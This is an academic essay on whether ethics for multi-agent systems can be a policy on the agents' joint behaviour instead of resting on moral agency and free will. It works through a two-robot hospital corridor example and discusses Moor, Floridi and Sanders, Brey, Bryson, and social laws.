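# Whether ethics for multi-agent systems can rest on system-wide policies rather than agency

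## Agents, joint behaviour, policies and moral agency

A multi-agent system is a set of two or more autonomous agents, artificial or human, whose actions affect one another in a shared environment. Examples include trading programs on one exchange, or a delivery robot and the nurses it must move around. People who want such a system to behave well can write rules for each agent, much as ordinary morality applies to each person, or they can set a standard for what the agents do together and leave open how each one contributes. The second approach raises the question of whether ethics can rest on a standard for the whole system instead of on moral agency and free will, as philosophers usually assume. Moral agency is the capacity to act rightly or wrongly. Free will is the control over one's choices that many philosophers think a person needs to deserve praise or blame.

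Computer scientists have no agreed definition of a multi-agent system. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2008), in *Multiagent Systems*, decline to give a precise one because earlier attempts contradict each other. They loosely define it as a system containing several autonomous entities whose information or interests diverge, or both. The definition given earlier is a little wider, so it also covers two robots that share all their data and work for one owner. Their information and interests don't diverge, but they can still get in each other's way. The feature that matters most here is that the outcome depends on the actions of all the agents, which the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* lists among its assumptions in a chapter on multi-agent systems.

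Because of that dependence, people who already worry about single agents also worry about groups of them. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will interact once in use. They sort the resulting failures by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may conflict, and agents that ought to compete, such as sellers in a market, may collude. They add that a group could develop goals that nobody can ascribe to any one member. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) makes the stronger claim that safety tests on single agents cannot predict what emerges when agents interact.

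### The corridor example

An example invented for this text helps define the remaining terms. Two delivery robots, A and B, cross a hospital wing many times a day. The wing has two parallel corridors, and each robot takes corridor 1 or corridor 2 on each crossing. The hospital needs one corridor, no matter which, to be free of robots so that staff can push a stretcher through.

| | B takes corridor 1 | B takes corridor 2 |
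|---|---|---|
| A takes corridor 1 | (1,1): permitted, corridor 2 is free | (1,2): not permitted, neither is free |
| A takes corridor 2 | (2,1): not permitted, neither is free | (2,2): permitted, corridor 1 is free |

The *joint behaviour* of the robots is what they do together. At a single moment it is a combination of actions, one for each agent, usually called a joint action. Over time it is a sequence of joint actions, called a run. *MACIE* (2025), a paper on explaining what groups of learning agents do, gives the standard notation. If agent *i* can choose from the set *A*ᵢ, the joint actions of *n* agents form the product *A*₁ × … × *A*ₙ. For the two robots that is {1,2} × {1,2}, the four pairs in the table. The number of possibilities grows quickly with more robots or more crossings. Ten robots with the same two corridors have 1,024 joint actions, and two robots making ten crossings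 have 4¹⁰ possible runs, a little over a million.

Here, a *policy* is a condition on joint behaviour that determines what is permitted. The hospital's policy permits only (1,1) and (2,2). Other policies, such as "Over a day, A and B spend about the same time waiting", apply only to a whole run, since no single crossing could satisfy or break them.

A policy states a *collective predicate*, which is true or false of the agents' joint behaviour and need not reduce to statements about each agent alone. "Both robots stay below walking pace" does reduce to a statement about A and a statement about B, so an inspector could check each robot separately. "One corridor is free" does not. Suppose the inspector has only A's log, and it reads "corridor 1". That entry is consistent with both (1,1), which the hospital permits, and (1,2), which breaks the policy. The same problem arises if the entry is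 "corridor 2", or if the inspector has only B's log, so inspecting one robot's move cannot show whether the policy holds. Neither move is bad in itself, because each corridor is a good choice if the other robot chooses it too.

### Two other things called a policy

The word already has one meaning in machine learning and another in part of the literature on ethical machines, and both can cause confusion here.

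In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a reward signal. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, describe what it learns as a policy, meaning a mapping from states of the environment to actions. The best policy earns the most reward over time, on average. From here on, *strategy* means this kind of decision rule, which belongs to one agent. In *MACIE*, a "joint policy" is a set of individual strategies, one per agent, each of which assigns probabilities to that agent's actions. It is not a condition on joint behaviour, though the phrase sounds like one. Suppose each robot picks its corridor by tossing a fair coin. The two coin-tossing rules together are a joint policy in the machine-learning sense, but they produce each of the four pairs a quarter of the time, so they break the hospital's policy on half of all crossings.

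The other use comes from Louise Dennis and her colleagues, who verify ethical reasoning in software. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) define an "ethical policy" as a finite set of ethical principles, ranked by how grave it is to violate each. In their example, an uncrewed aircraft has to make an emergency landing. Its policy ranks harming people as the gravest violation, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft, and damaging property. The aircraft may have up to four landing sites available: a field with overhead power lines, a field with people in it, an empty public road, and an empty field. The program prefers the plan whose violations are fewest and least grave. Dennis and Fisher tested every combination of available plans with model checking, which examines every possible execution of a model of the program. They confirmed, among other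 things, that the aircraft lands on the road only when no empty field is available.

A ranking of this sort helps one agent choose among its own options, even when all of them are bad. The hospital's condition is cruder. If A has broken down in corridor 1 and B in corridor 2, the condition is breached, but it does not specify which robot the staff should move first. However, the aircraft's ranking does not cover the case where two aircraft make landings that are each harmless but together close the only road to the hospital.

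### Machine ethics and Moor's four kinds of agent

Most work on making machines behave well is called machine ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* describes it as ethics for machines as subjects, in contrast to ethics for the people who use machines as objects. In the broad sense of the term, machines should act acceptably toward people and perhaps other machines, which could include plain product safety. In the narrow sense, a machine should weigh the values of different people and explain its reasoning. According to the article, it is doubtful that the term refers to one consistent notion. The weaker versions risk counting as "having an ethics" what few people would normally accept as such, while the stronger ones may describe machines that do not yet exist.

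Machine ethics has mostly studied one agent at a time. Knoks and Slavkovik note this when distinguishing it from the neighbouring study of normative multi-agent systems, which deals with how rules and norms shape the behaviour of many agents. Some machine ethicists see this as a gap. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) argues that even a fully ethical agent, if one were built, would have to work with others. *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2018) raises the question of whether agents that each behave ethically are enough for a well-coordinated society of agents, and cites Pagallo's view that they are not.

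The best-known classification of agents in machine ethics comes from the philosopher James Moor, who published it in 2006 and presented it to a general audience in 2009 in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. An *ethical-impact agent* is one whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. One of Moor's examples is a digital watch that helps its owner keep appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Examples include a cash machine that checks the balance and pays out the right amount, and a plane with an alarm that warns the pilot when the ground is too close. Both kinds have bad counterparts. For example, a computer that sends spam because of a virus is an implicit *un*ethical agent.

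An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information about many kinds of situation and work out what to do, including when its principles conflict. A *full ethical agent* also makes such judgements, but it has consciousness, intentionality (the way beliefs and desires are about something) and free will as well. Moor requires these three features only of full ethical agents, and his prime example is normal adult humans.

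Moor thinks robot ethics should aim at explicit agents and need not wait for full ones. He argues by comparison with a chess program, which has no consciousness but plays well because it takes in the right information about the game and processes it well. It has no free will either, and nobody thinks this disqualifies it from championship play. People may need moral freedom to overcome temptation and self-interest, but engineers could perhaps build a robot that resists both automatically. The comparison works only if acting ethically, like playing chess, consists entirely of making the right moves, an assumption that those who tie ethics to agency reject.

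*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) points out that the steps in Moor's scale are very uneven. The step from ethical-impact to implicit agents is small, the step to explicit agents is much harder, and a "huge gulf" separates those from full ethical agents. Dennis and Fisher take a full ethical agent to be one that can decide its own criteria of right and wrong, and their description does not mention consciousness. *Digital me ontology and ethics* (2020) notes that Moor never defines what an agent is.

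For multi-agent systems, the more important limit of Moor's scale is that it grades agents one by one. The hospital robots, as delivered, are ethical-impact agents. If each had a sensor that stopped it in front of patients, they would be implicit ethical agents. Two porters pushing trolleys in their place would be full ethical agents, with free will. In all three cases, the same two of the four combinations of moves leave a corridor free. An agent's position on the scale may matter a great deal for how reliably it keeps to the policy, and for whether anyone can fairly blame it when it doesn't, but that position doesn't affect whether a given pair of moves satisfies the policy.

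### Three claims and three positions

It is tempting to conclude from the porters that ethics has no need of agency. That conclusion runs together three separate claims:

- ethics can do without free will;
- ethics can do without mental states such as beliefs and intentions;
- ethics can do without agents as the things it judges.

Somebody can accept the claim about free will and reject the other two. A determinist may deny that people have free will because every choice follows from earlier causes, yet still judge them by their intentions. Dropping mental states is a further step, and it still leaves agents in place. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who defend a morality without minds, keep the agent as the thing that does good or evil. The claim about agents is separate from both. In the corridor example, the hospital judges a pair of moves, one made by A and the other by B, and no agent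 made the pair. Someone could judge the porters' joint behaviour in this way while believing that both porters have minds and free will. So an argument that robots can be ethical without consciousness, like Moor's, does not establish that joint behaviour is a proper object of ethical judgement.

Drawing on recent philosophy, Knoks and Slavkovik distinguish evaluative categories, such as good and bad, from deontic ones, such as right, wrong, forbidden and permissible. Few people would object to calling a blocked wing a bad state of affairs, whoever or whatever blocked it. On their account, though, right and wrong are properties of the actions open to an agent. "Permitted" is also deontic, but a policy applies it to a combination of actions that may not be open to any single agent. The positions that follow differ on whether this is a harmless extension of the word or a mistake about what ethics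 is.

The *policy position* holds that the ethical standard for a multi-agent system can be a condition on its joint behaviour, which can be applied without deciding whether any agent has free will or a mind. The *agency position* holds that ethical conduct requires agents that can understand what is right and act on it, so a system without such agents can at most behave acceptably. The *sociotechnical position* holds that a multi-agent system needs both norms, which are rules that its agents are able to break, and identified people or organisations that are accountable when agents break them.

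Each label covers a range of views. Writers on agency disagree about how much freedom an agent needs. *Immune Moral Models* (2021) cites Dyrkolbotn and colleagues, who hold that even an explicit ethical agent must know what is ethical and have enough autonomy to choose the unethical action. Moor requires less of the same kind of agent. An ethics for single agents can also take account of other agents. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) includes a principle of respect for autonomy, which forbids an agent to adopt a plan that it is rationally bound to believe will conflict with another agent's ethical plan, unless the other agent has given informed consent. Robot A could follow this principle, but whether that would keep it out of the stretcher's way depends on what it has reason to believe about robot B.

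## The policy position: judging the system without free will or mental states

Nobody seems to have defended the whole policy position in a single paper, so the case for it has to draw on several writers, each of whom supplies one part and would object to others. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders supply the largest part. In *Artificial Evil*, they started from the traditional division between moral evil, such as war and torture, which humans produce, and natural evil, such as earthquakes and disease. They thought that autonomous programs on computer networks had revealed a hybrid kind. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they then argued that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility.

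### Agents at a level of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders think that whether something is an agent depends on the *level of abstraction*, the set of features, or "observables", that an observer has chosen to record. In *The Ethics of Information* (2013), Floridi restates the argument at length and compares the method to Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. Turing fixed a setting, a conversation through a computer terminal, and asked what a machine would have to do to count as intelligent there, without defining thinking.

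At a very coarse level, an agent is anything that has effects on its environment, so an earthquake is one. Floridi and Sanders add three criteria to exclude such cases:

- *interactivity*: the agent and its environment can act on each other;
- *autonomy*: the agent can change its state without a prompt from outside;
- *adaptability*: the agent's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

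Floridi imagines watching various things through a video camera for thirty seconds. A pendulum keeps changing its state but responds to nothing, so it is only autonomous. A postbox takes in letters and does nothing else, so it is only interactive. A person meets all three criteria.

His most detailed example is Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie described in 1961. It consists of 304 matchboxes, one for each position it can face, containing coloured beads that stand for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random from the right box and plays that move. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads drawn during the game. The operator doubles them after a draw and quadruples them after a win. Eventually, Menace never loses.

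An observer who watches Menace play one game can't tell how it picks its moves and sees no sign of learning. An observer who watches a whole tournament sees Menace improve, so at that level it is adaptable and counts as an agent. But an observer who can also look inside the boxes sees a fixed procedure for adding and removing beads, so at that level Menace isn't adaptable and doesn't count as an agent. Floridi accepts all three descriptions. He says the purpose of the inquiry has to justify the choice between them, and that the tournament level suits most modern software because its users cannot see the code.

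Critics dispute this step. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* takes the designer's view and argues that an agent controlled by a table it cannot modify is not a moral agent, so its designer bears full responsibility for what it does. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* finds difficulties with all three criteria. The dispute matters a great deal to Floridi and Sanders, since the same matchboxes are an agent to one observer and not to another, but it matters less to the policy position. In the hospital example, someone who can read the robots' code and someone who can't will agree on whether a corridor was free, as long as both record where the robots were. The hospital still has to choose what to record, but it doesn't have to decide whether the robots are agents.

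### Morality as a threshold

Floridi and Sanders define a moral agent as an agent that can cause moral good or evil. Floridi illustrates this with two agents, H and W, who look after a patient in a hospital. Both record the patient's condition, make flexible decisions about treatment, and revise their procedures when treatments succeed or fail. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is human and the other is a program, but an observer can't tell which is which. Floridi concludes that anyone who can't tell them apart should count both as moral agents.

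He and Sanders then define how good such an agent is. A *threshold function* takes the values of all the observables and returns another value, which people compare with an agreed limit called the *tolerance*. If *o*(*t*) stands for the observables at time *t*, *f* for the threshold function and *τ* for the tolerance, the agent is morally good when

*f*(*o*(*t*)) ≤ *τ* at every time *t*.

Floridi gives the example of a hospital thermostat that monitors the patients as well as the temperature. Its threshold function is the distance between the patients' actual and desired well-being, and the thermostat is good if it keeps that distance within the tolerance.

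In the 2004 version, an agent is evil if even one of its actions violates the threshold, so a spam filter would be evil after misfiling one message. Floridi later suggests that a fixed percentage of misfiled mail would be a more realistic threshold for the filter. He also says that people set the tolerance by ethical judgement, and he doubts that anyone could write down a complete threshold function for human beings. So what Floridi and Sanders call "mind-less morality" does not require the agent being judged to have a mind, but it still depends on minds to set the standard.

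### The objections about goals, intentions, freedom and responsibility

Floridi answers four objections to counting programs as moral agents. One is that a program has no goals. He replies that many programs do pursue goals, and that adding goals to the observables wouldn't help distinguish H from W. He leaves goals out so that the account can also cover groups and institutions.

Another objection is that a moral agent must mean to do what it does and be aware of doing it. Floridi replies that nobody has guaranteed access to another agent's intentions, so an assessment should rest on what observers can record. In his view, intentions become relevant later, when people ask whether the agent deserves praise or blame. He adds that a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, could already assess human beings as if they had no mental states.

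The objection from freedom is that a program doesn't choose its actions freely and therefore can't act morally. Floridi's answer has several steps:

1. Artificial agents are already free in the sense that they are non-deterministic systems, and people can be sure of no more than this about human beings.
2. Such agents could have acted differently had they chosen differently.
3. They could have chosen differently, because they are interactive, informed, autonomous and adaptive.
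4. Once an agent's actions can cause good or evil, it is unclear what more it needs in order to take part in morality. People who still insist on freedom must really mean that a program can't be held responsible, which is a separate objection.

Floridi is pleased that this avoids what he regards as the endless debate about determinism. However, the first three steps are a weak defence of machine freedom. The robot that tosses a coin to pick its corridor is non-deterministic, but chance doesn't give it control over where it goes. Menace would have played differently if the operator had drawn a different bead, and it is hard to see any other sense in which it could have "chosen differently". Its adaptability, one of the grounds for the third step, also disappears when someone opens the boxes.

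The fourth step is that an agent's conduct can meet or violate a moral standard whether or not the agent is free. This step doesn't depend on the other three. The policy position needs only a version of this claim for joint behaviour, so its defenders can admit that the robots, and even the porters, have no freedom in any interesting sense.

Floridi thinks only the objection from responsibility has real strength. He concedes that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame a program. But he separates deserving blame from being accountable, by which he means being the source of good or evil. (The sociotechnical position uses "accountability" more broadly, to include having to explain an outcome and bear its consequences.) For example, parents judge the conduct of children who are too young to be responsible. A search-and-rescue dog can save a life even if it treats the search as a game. Oedipus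 tried not to kill his father but was still the source of that evil when he did.

These cases show that people can evaluate events without blaming anyone. It is less clear that they show the dog is a moral agent, since someone could call the rescue good without calling the dog an agent. *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* objects that Floridi and Sanders replace the usual meaning of agency with a narrower one and never show why anyone should accept it. It also says that they equate moral responsibility with the ability to cause moral effects. That misreads Floridi and Sanders, who separate the two, but the objection to their definition still holds. The policy position can avoid this objection by evaluating the robots' joint behaviour without claiming that they are moral agents.

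### Moving the threshold from the agent to the system

The policy position takes the threshold that Floridi and Sanders apply to an agent and applies it to the observables of the whole system. Suppose that agent *i* has observables *o*ᵢ. A separate test for each agent has the form *f*ᵢ(*o*ᵢ) ≤ *τ*ᵢ, whereas a policy uses one function for all of them:

*F*(*o*₁, …, *o*ₙ) ≤ *τ*.

In the hospital, *F* can be the number of corridors containing a robot, with a tolerance of 1. Then *F* is 1 for (1,1) and (2,2), which pass, and 2 for (1,2) and (2,1), which fail. Separate tests on each robot's choice can't reproduce these results. To pass both (1,1) and (2,2), the tests must allow each robot to use either corridor, so they also pass (1,2).

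Floridi and Sanders could respond by adding B's position to the observables for A. A's test could then detect a blocked wing. But suppose A enters corridor 1 while B is parked elsewhere, and B enters corridor 2 a minute later. This violates A's threshold, so A becomes evil because of something B did. Under the policy position, the verdict is only that the combination isn't permitted, which leaves open whether A, B, a programmer or the person who wrote the timetable was at fault.

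They could also treat the two robots together as one agent. They allow organisations to be moral agents, and Floridi describes a company as something that interacts with others, changes its own state and adapts its strategies. This works for a fleet of robots that learns, but not for two robots on fixed timetables that block the wing every morning at nine, because the pair never adapts and so isn't an agent. Under the hospital's policy, the blocked wing is a breach in either case.

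The step from agents to systems needs its own defence, which the 2004 argument can't provide. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* presents that argument as moving from the three criteria of agency, through the ability to cause good or evil, to the claim that artificial agents can perform morally significant actions. Like Moor's argument, it leaves open whether joint behaviour can properly be judged. Matteo Turilli's ethical protocols translate ethical principles into requirements on how a system operates. They offer a method for building such standards, but not an argument for them.

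### Distributed morality

Floridi himself offers part of the missing defence in *Distributed Morality in an Information Society* (2012), where he argues that morally significant actions can result from many small interactions that are morally neutral, or at least negligible. He calls this *distributed morality* and explicitly excludes cases that reduce to a sum of individual actions that were already good or bad.

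Floridi's model is distributed knowledge, an idea from logic. Suppose Alice knows only that either the car is in the garage or Jill has taken it, and Bob knows only that the car isn't in the garage. Neither knows that Jill has taken the car, but this follows from what they know together. He thinks that the result of combined actions can likewise be morally significant even when none of the individual actions is.

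Floridi supposes that most actions fall below a threshold of moral significance because their effects are too small or cancel each other out. Environments can therefore absorb some bad behaviour. One speeding driver may cause no harm because the other drivers and the road leave enough margin for error, but that margin would disappear if everyone sped. Small good actions can fail to make a difference for the same reason, unless something combines them. Floridi uses the word *infraethics* for arrangements that are morally neutral in themselves but help or hinder this combination.

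He also judges actions by their impact on the environment and those who live in it, rather than by the motives behind them. Since a multi-agent system might have no mind, talk of its motives would only be a metaphor. He proposes to treat even human participants as mindless for this purpose. The hospital judges its robots and porters in almost the same way.

Most of Floridi's examples are charitable schemes. The Co-operative Bank in Britain offered credit cards linked to charities and paid the chosen charity £15 for each account opened, £2.50 more if the customer used the account within six months, and 25p for every £100 spent. Oxfam's cards raised £3 million between 1994 and 2007. These examples don't support the policy position as well as the hospital corridors do. The £3 million is the sum of many small payments, and someone who judges actions one at a time can say that each payment did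 a tiny amount of good. In the hospital, neither robot's move does any harm by itself, so there are no small harms to add up. Floridi's negative example is the tragedy of the commons, in which many people overuse a shared resource until it is ruined. This is more like the speeding drivers, because each use is tolerable only while the total stays low enough.

*Floridi's Information Ethics as Macro-Ethics and Info-Computational Agent-Based Models* interprets Floridi's wider theory as an ethics focused on systems and networks of agents. That is fair, but Floridi doesn't dispense with agents. When A and B together bring about something significant, he attributes the action to a "supra-agent" C made up of both. The policy position can use his account of how the harm or benefit arises without counting C as an agent.

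### Brey on arrangements and Bryson on what ethics is for

The philosopher Philip Brey doesn't think that artifacts are moral agents. In *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (2014), he keeps the ordinary conception of a moral agent as something that can reason about right and wrong, is expected to act rightly, and is morally responsible for what it does. He criticises Floridi and Sanders for dropping responsibility from the definition, and suggests the term "quasi-moral agent" for programs that can deliberate about morality but can't be morally responsible.

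Brey still thinks that philosophers have neglected the moral role of objects. A computer network that gives all users equal bandwidth is more just than one that gives extra bandwidth to some of them at random, even if neither network changes how anyone behaves. To study such cases he proposes *structural ethics*, which analyses how arrangements of people and things produce good or bad outcomes, evaluates those arrangements, and recommends changes. For example, someone assessing surveillance cameras in a public square would examine the hardware and software, the operators and the rules they follow, the room where they watch the images, and who else can get into it. The assessor would then check these parts, and the relations between them, against a set of privacy requirements.

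A *moral factor* is any part of the system that influences the moral outcome, whether or not it has a mind. If the desired outcome is that cars drive safely, a speed bump is an intended positive factor, a pothole that makes drivers slow down is an accidental positive factor, and oil that somebody deliberately pours on the road is an intended negative factor. The rescue dog and the hospital robots are also moral factors, and calling them that avoids the trouble that Floridi and Sanders have with the word "agent".

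Brey shows that a person can evaluate an arrangement morally while keeping the strictest view of who is a moral agent. His argument helps the policy position, but he doesn't hold that position himself. He intends structural ethics to complement *individual ethics*, which assesses what people do and why. Structural ethics leads to redesigning the arrangement, while individual ethics mostly leads to appeals for people to act differently, which assume that they have free will. When an outcome has many causes, Brey uses the structural analysis to work out how much responsibility each human being bears.

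Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, redefines ethics by its function, as the whole set of behaviours that maintains a society, including those that distinguish it from other societies. She defines a moral agent as anything a society holds responsible for its actions. Neither definition mentions free will or mental states, and the definition of ethics already includes an effect on the group.

One of her examples concerns yeast, which digests food outside its cells by releasing enzymes. The enzymes take resources to make, and they also feed neighbouring cells. One strain makes more than is useful, and another makes too little and lives partly off the first. The population makes the best use of the available food when it contains both strains, so the mixture, which is a feature of the group, is what matters. An observer who judged cell by cell might instead approve of the first strain and condemn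 the second.

Bryson warns that facts of this sort don't settle what people ought to do. She accepts that on her definition the Nazis had an ethics, and says that anyone who wants to rank societies must first specify a measure. This concession bears on the charge that a policy has no moral content of its own. Her practical advice also differs from anything in Floridi. She thinks people could build AI systems that count as moral agents but shouldn't, and that responsibility for what a machine does should lie with its owner or operator, or with the manufacturer if it malfunctions.

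### Four arguments for a standard on joint behaviour

From these writers it is possible to reconstruct four arguments. None of them sets the arguments out in this form, and the conclusions are stronger than some of them would accept. One argument starts from what people are able to check:

1. People with suitable records can check whether joint behaviour met a condition.
2. They can't check what the agents intended or whether the agents had minds.
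3. An ethical standard for a multi-agent system should be one that people can check.
4. Therefore the standard should be a condition on joint behaviour.

Premise 3 is the most open to attack. Courts regularly decide what a defendant intended from indirect evidence, and they treat an accidental killing differently from a murder although the victim is equally dead. Certainty about intentions isn't necessary for them to matter. A defender can retreat to the claim that the standard people use to *monitor* a system should be checkable. This is much easier to accept, but it leaves room for other standards when people are assigning blame. The argument also supports checking each agent's behaviour just as well as it supports checking what they do together, so it needs help from an argument about interaction:

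1. Some harms result from a combination of actions, none of which is wrong in itself.
2. Standards that assess each agent's actions separately don't detect these harms.
3. An ethics for multi-agent systems should detect them.
4. Therefore it needs at least one standard for joint behaviour.

This argument is the best of the four because only it gives a reason to prefer joint behaviour over individual behaviour. The corridor example establishes premise 1 if the robots cannot know about each other. Premise 2 is the weak point, because an ethics for individuals can include a duty to find out what others are doing and adjust to it. On that view, A did something wrong by entering the corridor without checking where B was. The policy theorist can answer that this duty depends on the joint standard for its content, because A has to know that the wing needs a free corridor before it can know what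 to check for. That answer is plausible, but it makes the policy a guide for individual ethics and doesn't show that the policy can replace it.

The third argument concerns the power of designers. Brey's structural ethics, with its emphasis on redesign, suggests something like this:

1. The designers and operators of an artificial multi-agent system control the rules under which its agents interact.
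2. Setting those rules well is a more reliable way to prevent harm than relying on each agent's moral judgement.
3. People who can prevent harm reliably should do so.
4. Therefore they should put their ethical effort into a policy for the system.

The premise about control causes the most difficulty here. It is true of the hospital, which owns both robots, but only partly true of a stock exchange, which sets the rules of trading but doesn't write the trading programs. Nallur and Collier (2019), in *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems*, argue that approaches where a designer fixes ethical principles in advance assume a single moral agent facing a recipient. They expect several actors to share moral responsibility more and more often, so they prefer an ethics that emerges among the agents. Floridi gives further reasons to doubt the premise about control. Teams write most software,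 they use ready-made components whose quality may be uncertain, and programs on the same system can interact in ways nobody foresaw.

This argument is in some tension with the work of Floridi and Sanders. As agents become more adaptable, they more clearly count as agents, and their designers have less control over what they do. A defender of policies can reply that designers don't need to control the agents in detail. For example, a hospital with a lock on each corridor door could keep one corridor free, whatever the robots had learned. So premise 1 requires control only over the part of the environment the policy covers, though in an open network nobody may have even that.

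The last argument is about the order in which people should settle questions:

1. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone has free will, and there is no sign that they will soon agree.
2. Hospitals, exchanges and other operators have to decide now what their systems may do.
3. Whether joint behaviour meets an ethical standard doesn't depend on whether the agents have free will.
4. Therefore operators can apply an ethical standard without settling the dispute first.

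Premises 1 and 2 are hard to deny. Premise 3 is true if "ethical standard" means the hospital's policy, since the two porters from the earlier example either leave a corridor free or don't. The agency side objects to the word "ethical". *Moral zombies* holds that a moral agent must govern itself and respond to reasons, because these capacities make an agent responsible for its actions. Someone who accepts this might say that the hospital has a good safety rule but not yet an ethical standard.

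The objection doesn't rely on any view about determinism, so the policy theorist can't escape it by avoiding the free-will debate. But the objection is partly about how to classify the rule, and Brey's example of unequal bandwidth gives the policy theorist a reasonable reply. People call that network unjust, a moral criticism they can make without first deciding whether the network or any of its users responds to reasons. It is still disputed whether such a criticism makes sense on its own or only because somebody is able to act on it.

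## How a policy on joint behaviour is written, checked and enforced

A hospital that wants to change an arrangement has to state its policy precisely enough to check, even if people can criticise an arrangement that nobody can change.

### A policy as a set

For two agents with action sets *A*₁ and *A*₂, a policy at a single moment is a set *P* ⊆ *A*₁ × *A*₂ of permitted joint actions. The hospital's policy is *P* = {(1,1), (2,2)}. An inspector who knows both actions checks compliance by looking up whether the pair is in *P*.

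Over time, a policy is a set of permitted runs. The simplest way to build one is to require a joint action from *P* at every step. Two robots making ten crossings then have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 permitted runs out of 1,048,576, so robots that chose by coin toss would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of keeping a corridor free all ten times. Some sets of runs can't be built step by step. For example, a policy that A and B wait about equally long over a day permits A to wait all morning, provided that B waits all afternoon.

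### Why separate permissions can't express the hospital's policy

The policy would be *decomposable* if the designer could write a list of permitted actions for each robot, *L*₁ for A and *L*₂ for B, so that *P* = *L*₁ × *L*₂. The robots would then meet the policy exactly when each kept to its own list. No such lists exist, because any lists that permit both (1,1) and (2,2) also permit (1,2), which isn't in *P*, just as separate tests on each robot would.

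The designer might settle for lists that permit less than *P* but never permit a breach. Suppose A's list contains both corridors. B's list must contain at least one. If it contains corridor 1, the lists permit (2,1), and if it contains corridor 2, they permit (1,2). Both pairs block the wing, so A's list can contain only one corridor. The same is true of B's list, and the two corridors must match, so the only non-empty products inside *P* are {1} × {1} and {2} × {2}.

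This leaves the designer with two options. One is to impose a convention, such as "always take corridor 1". This guarantees a free corridor but rules out (2,2), which was harmless. If a leak closes corridor 1, the robots are stuck, even though the hospital would have allowed both to use corridor 2. The convention can depend on anything both robots can observe, such as the date, but on any given day it still rules out one of the permitted pairs.

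The other option is to let the robots communicate. A picks a corridor and tells B, and B takes the same one. B's list is then {1} if A picked corridor 1 and {2} if A picked corridor 2. This allows every pair in *P* and no others, and the message needs only one bit. But someone has to decide which robot chooses, and if the message gets lost, B has to wait or guess.

With three robots, the hospital permits 2 of the 8 joint actions, (1,1,1) and (2,2,2). Robots that toss coins now block the wing on three crossings out of four, up from one in two. With ten robots, the hospital permits 2 of the 1,024 joint actions. The argument about lists still applies, so a convention rules out one of the two permitted joint actions, however many robots there are. Adding robots therefore makes the convention more valuable but no more restrictive.

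A rule can also bind one agent while mentioning the others. *Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation* (Odelstad and Boman, 2018) describes robots that collect nuclear waste on a grid, each surrounded by a protected area of nine squares. Under one norm, a robot whose area doesn't overlap another robot's may not move so that the two areas overlap by two or three squares, though an overlap of one square is acceptable.

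This works if the robots take turns. Suppose instead that two robots are three columns and two rows apart, and both move at once. One moves a column closer, which alone would create an overlap of one square. The other moves a row closer, which alone would create no overlap. Together, the moves create an overlap of two squares, although each was acceptable given the other robot's starting position.

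### Social laws

A *social law*, such as the hospital's "always take corridor 1", restricts each agent's available actions in advance so that the system as a whole behaves acceptably. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) had in mind projects such as a Stanford plan to fill a building with about 100 mobile robots and let members of the department program them individually.

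Shoham and Tennenholtz prefer to coordinate robots with rules such as "keep to the right of the path", which prevents head-on collisions without negotiation and still lets each programmer plan routes. They reject two extremes. In the first, a single programmer writes every robot's program, but it is unreasonable to expect one person to control all the robots, and that person would have to start again whenever a robot joined or left. In the second, programmers do as they like, and the robots negotiate or appeal to a central controller whenever they get in each other's way, which might produce more conflicts than anyone could handle.

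In one formal model, a constraint forbids an agent from taking a particular action whenever the agent's state meets a particular condition. A social law is a set of these constraints, with at most one for each action, and every agent is subject to the same law.

They define a useful law in terms of *focal states*, the states that an agent might want to travel between. A law is useful if, for any two focal states, every agent can construct a plan that is certain to take it from one to the other, whatever the other law-abiding agents do. A stricter law makes planning easier by making the other agents more predictable, but it also leaves each agent fewer actions to use. For example, a law that forbade all movement would prevent every collision, but it would be useless because no agent could travel between focal states.

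Their main example concerns robots on a grid of *n* × *n* cells, where two robots collide if they are in the same cell. If the robots can't sense each other, *Traffic Law 1* requires them all to keep moving along a single winding path that visits every cell and returns to its start. They never collide, and each eventually reaches any destination. But on a grid of 100 × 100 cells, a robot that has to return to the cell it has just left needs another 9,999 moves.

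If the robots can sense their immediate neighbours, *Traffic Law 2* does much better. It lays a coarser grid of one-way streets over the original one. Robots enter junctions in order of arrival and follow a prescribed route inside each block between the streets. When the robots are few compared with the size of a large grid, a trip that takes *t* steps on an empty grid takes about *t* + 2*n* steps under this law. A trip of *n* steps therefore takes about three times as long as it would for a lone robot. The robots use hardly any extra energy on long trips, because they can switch off while they wait.

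Shoham and Tennenholtz designed these laws by hand. They also studied whether a computer could find a useful law, given a description of what the agents can do and where they may need to go. They proved that the general problem is *NP-complete*, which roughly means that a computer can check a proposed law quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Even with only 20 states and two actions, and at least one action allowed in each state, there are 3²⁰ possible laws to search, or about 3.5 billion. The search can be slow, because designers need to do it only once, before the system starts. Shoham and Tennenholtz also identify conditions under which the problem becomes easy.

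There are often several useful laws to choose from. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, recommend the one that restricts agents least, so that they have more room to adjust when their abilities or goals change. In the corridor example, "always take corridor 1" and "always take corridor 2" are equally restrictive, so the hospital has to pick one arbitrarily.

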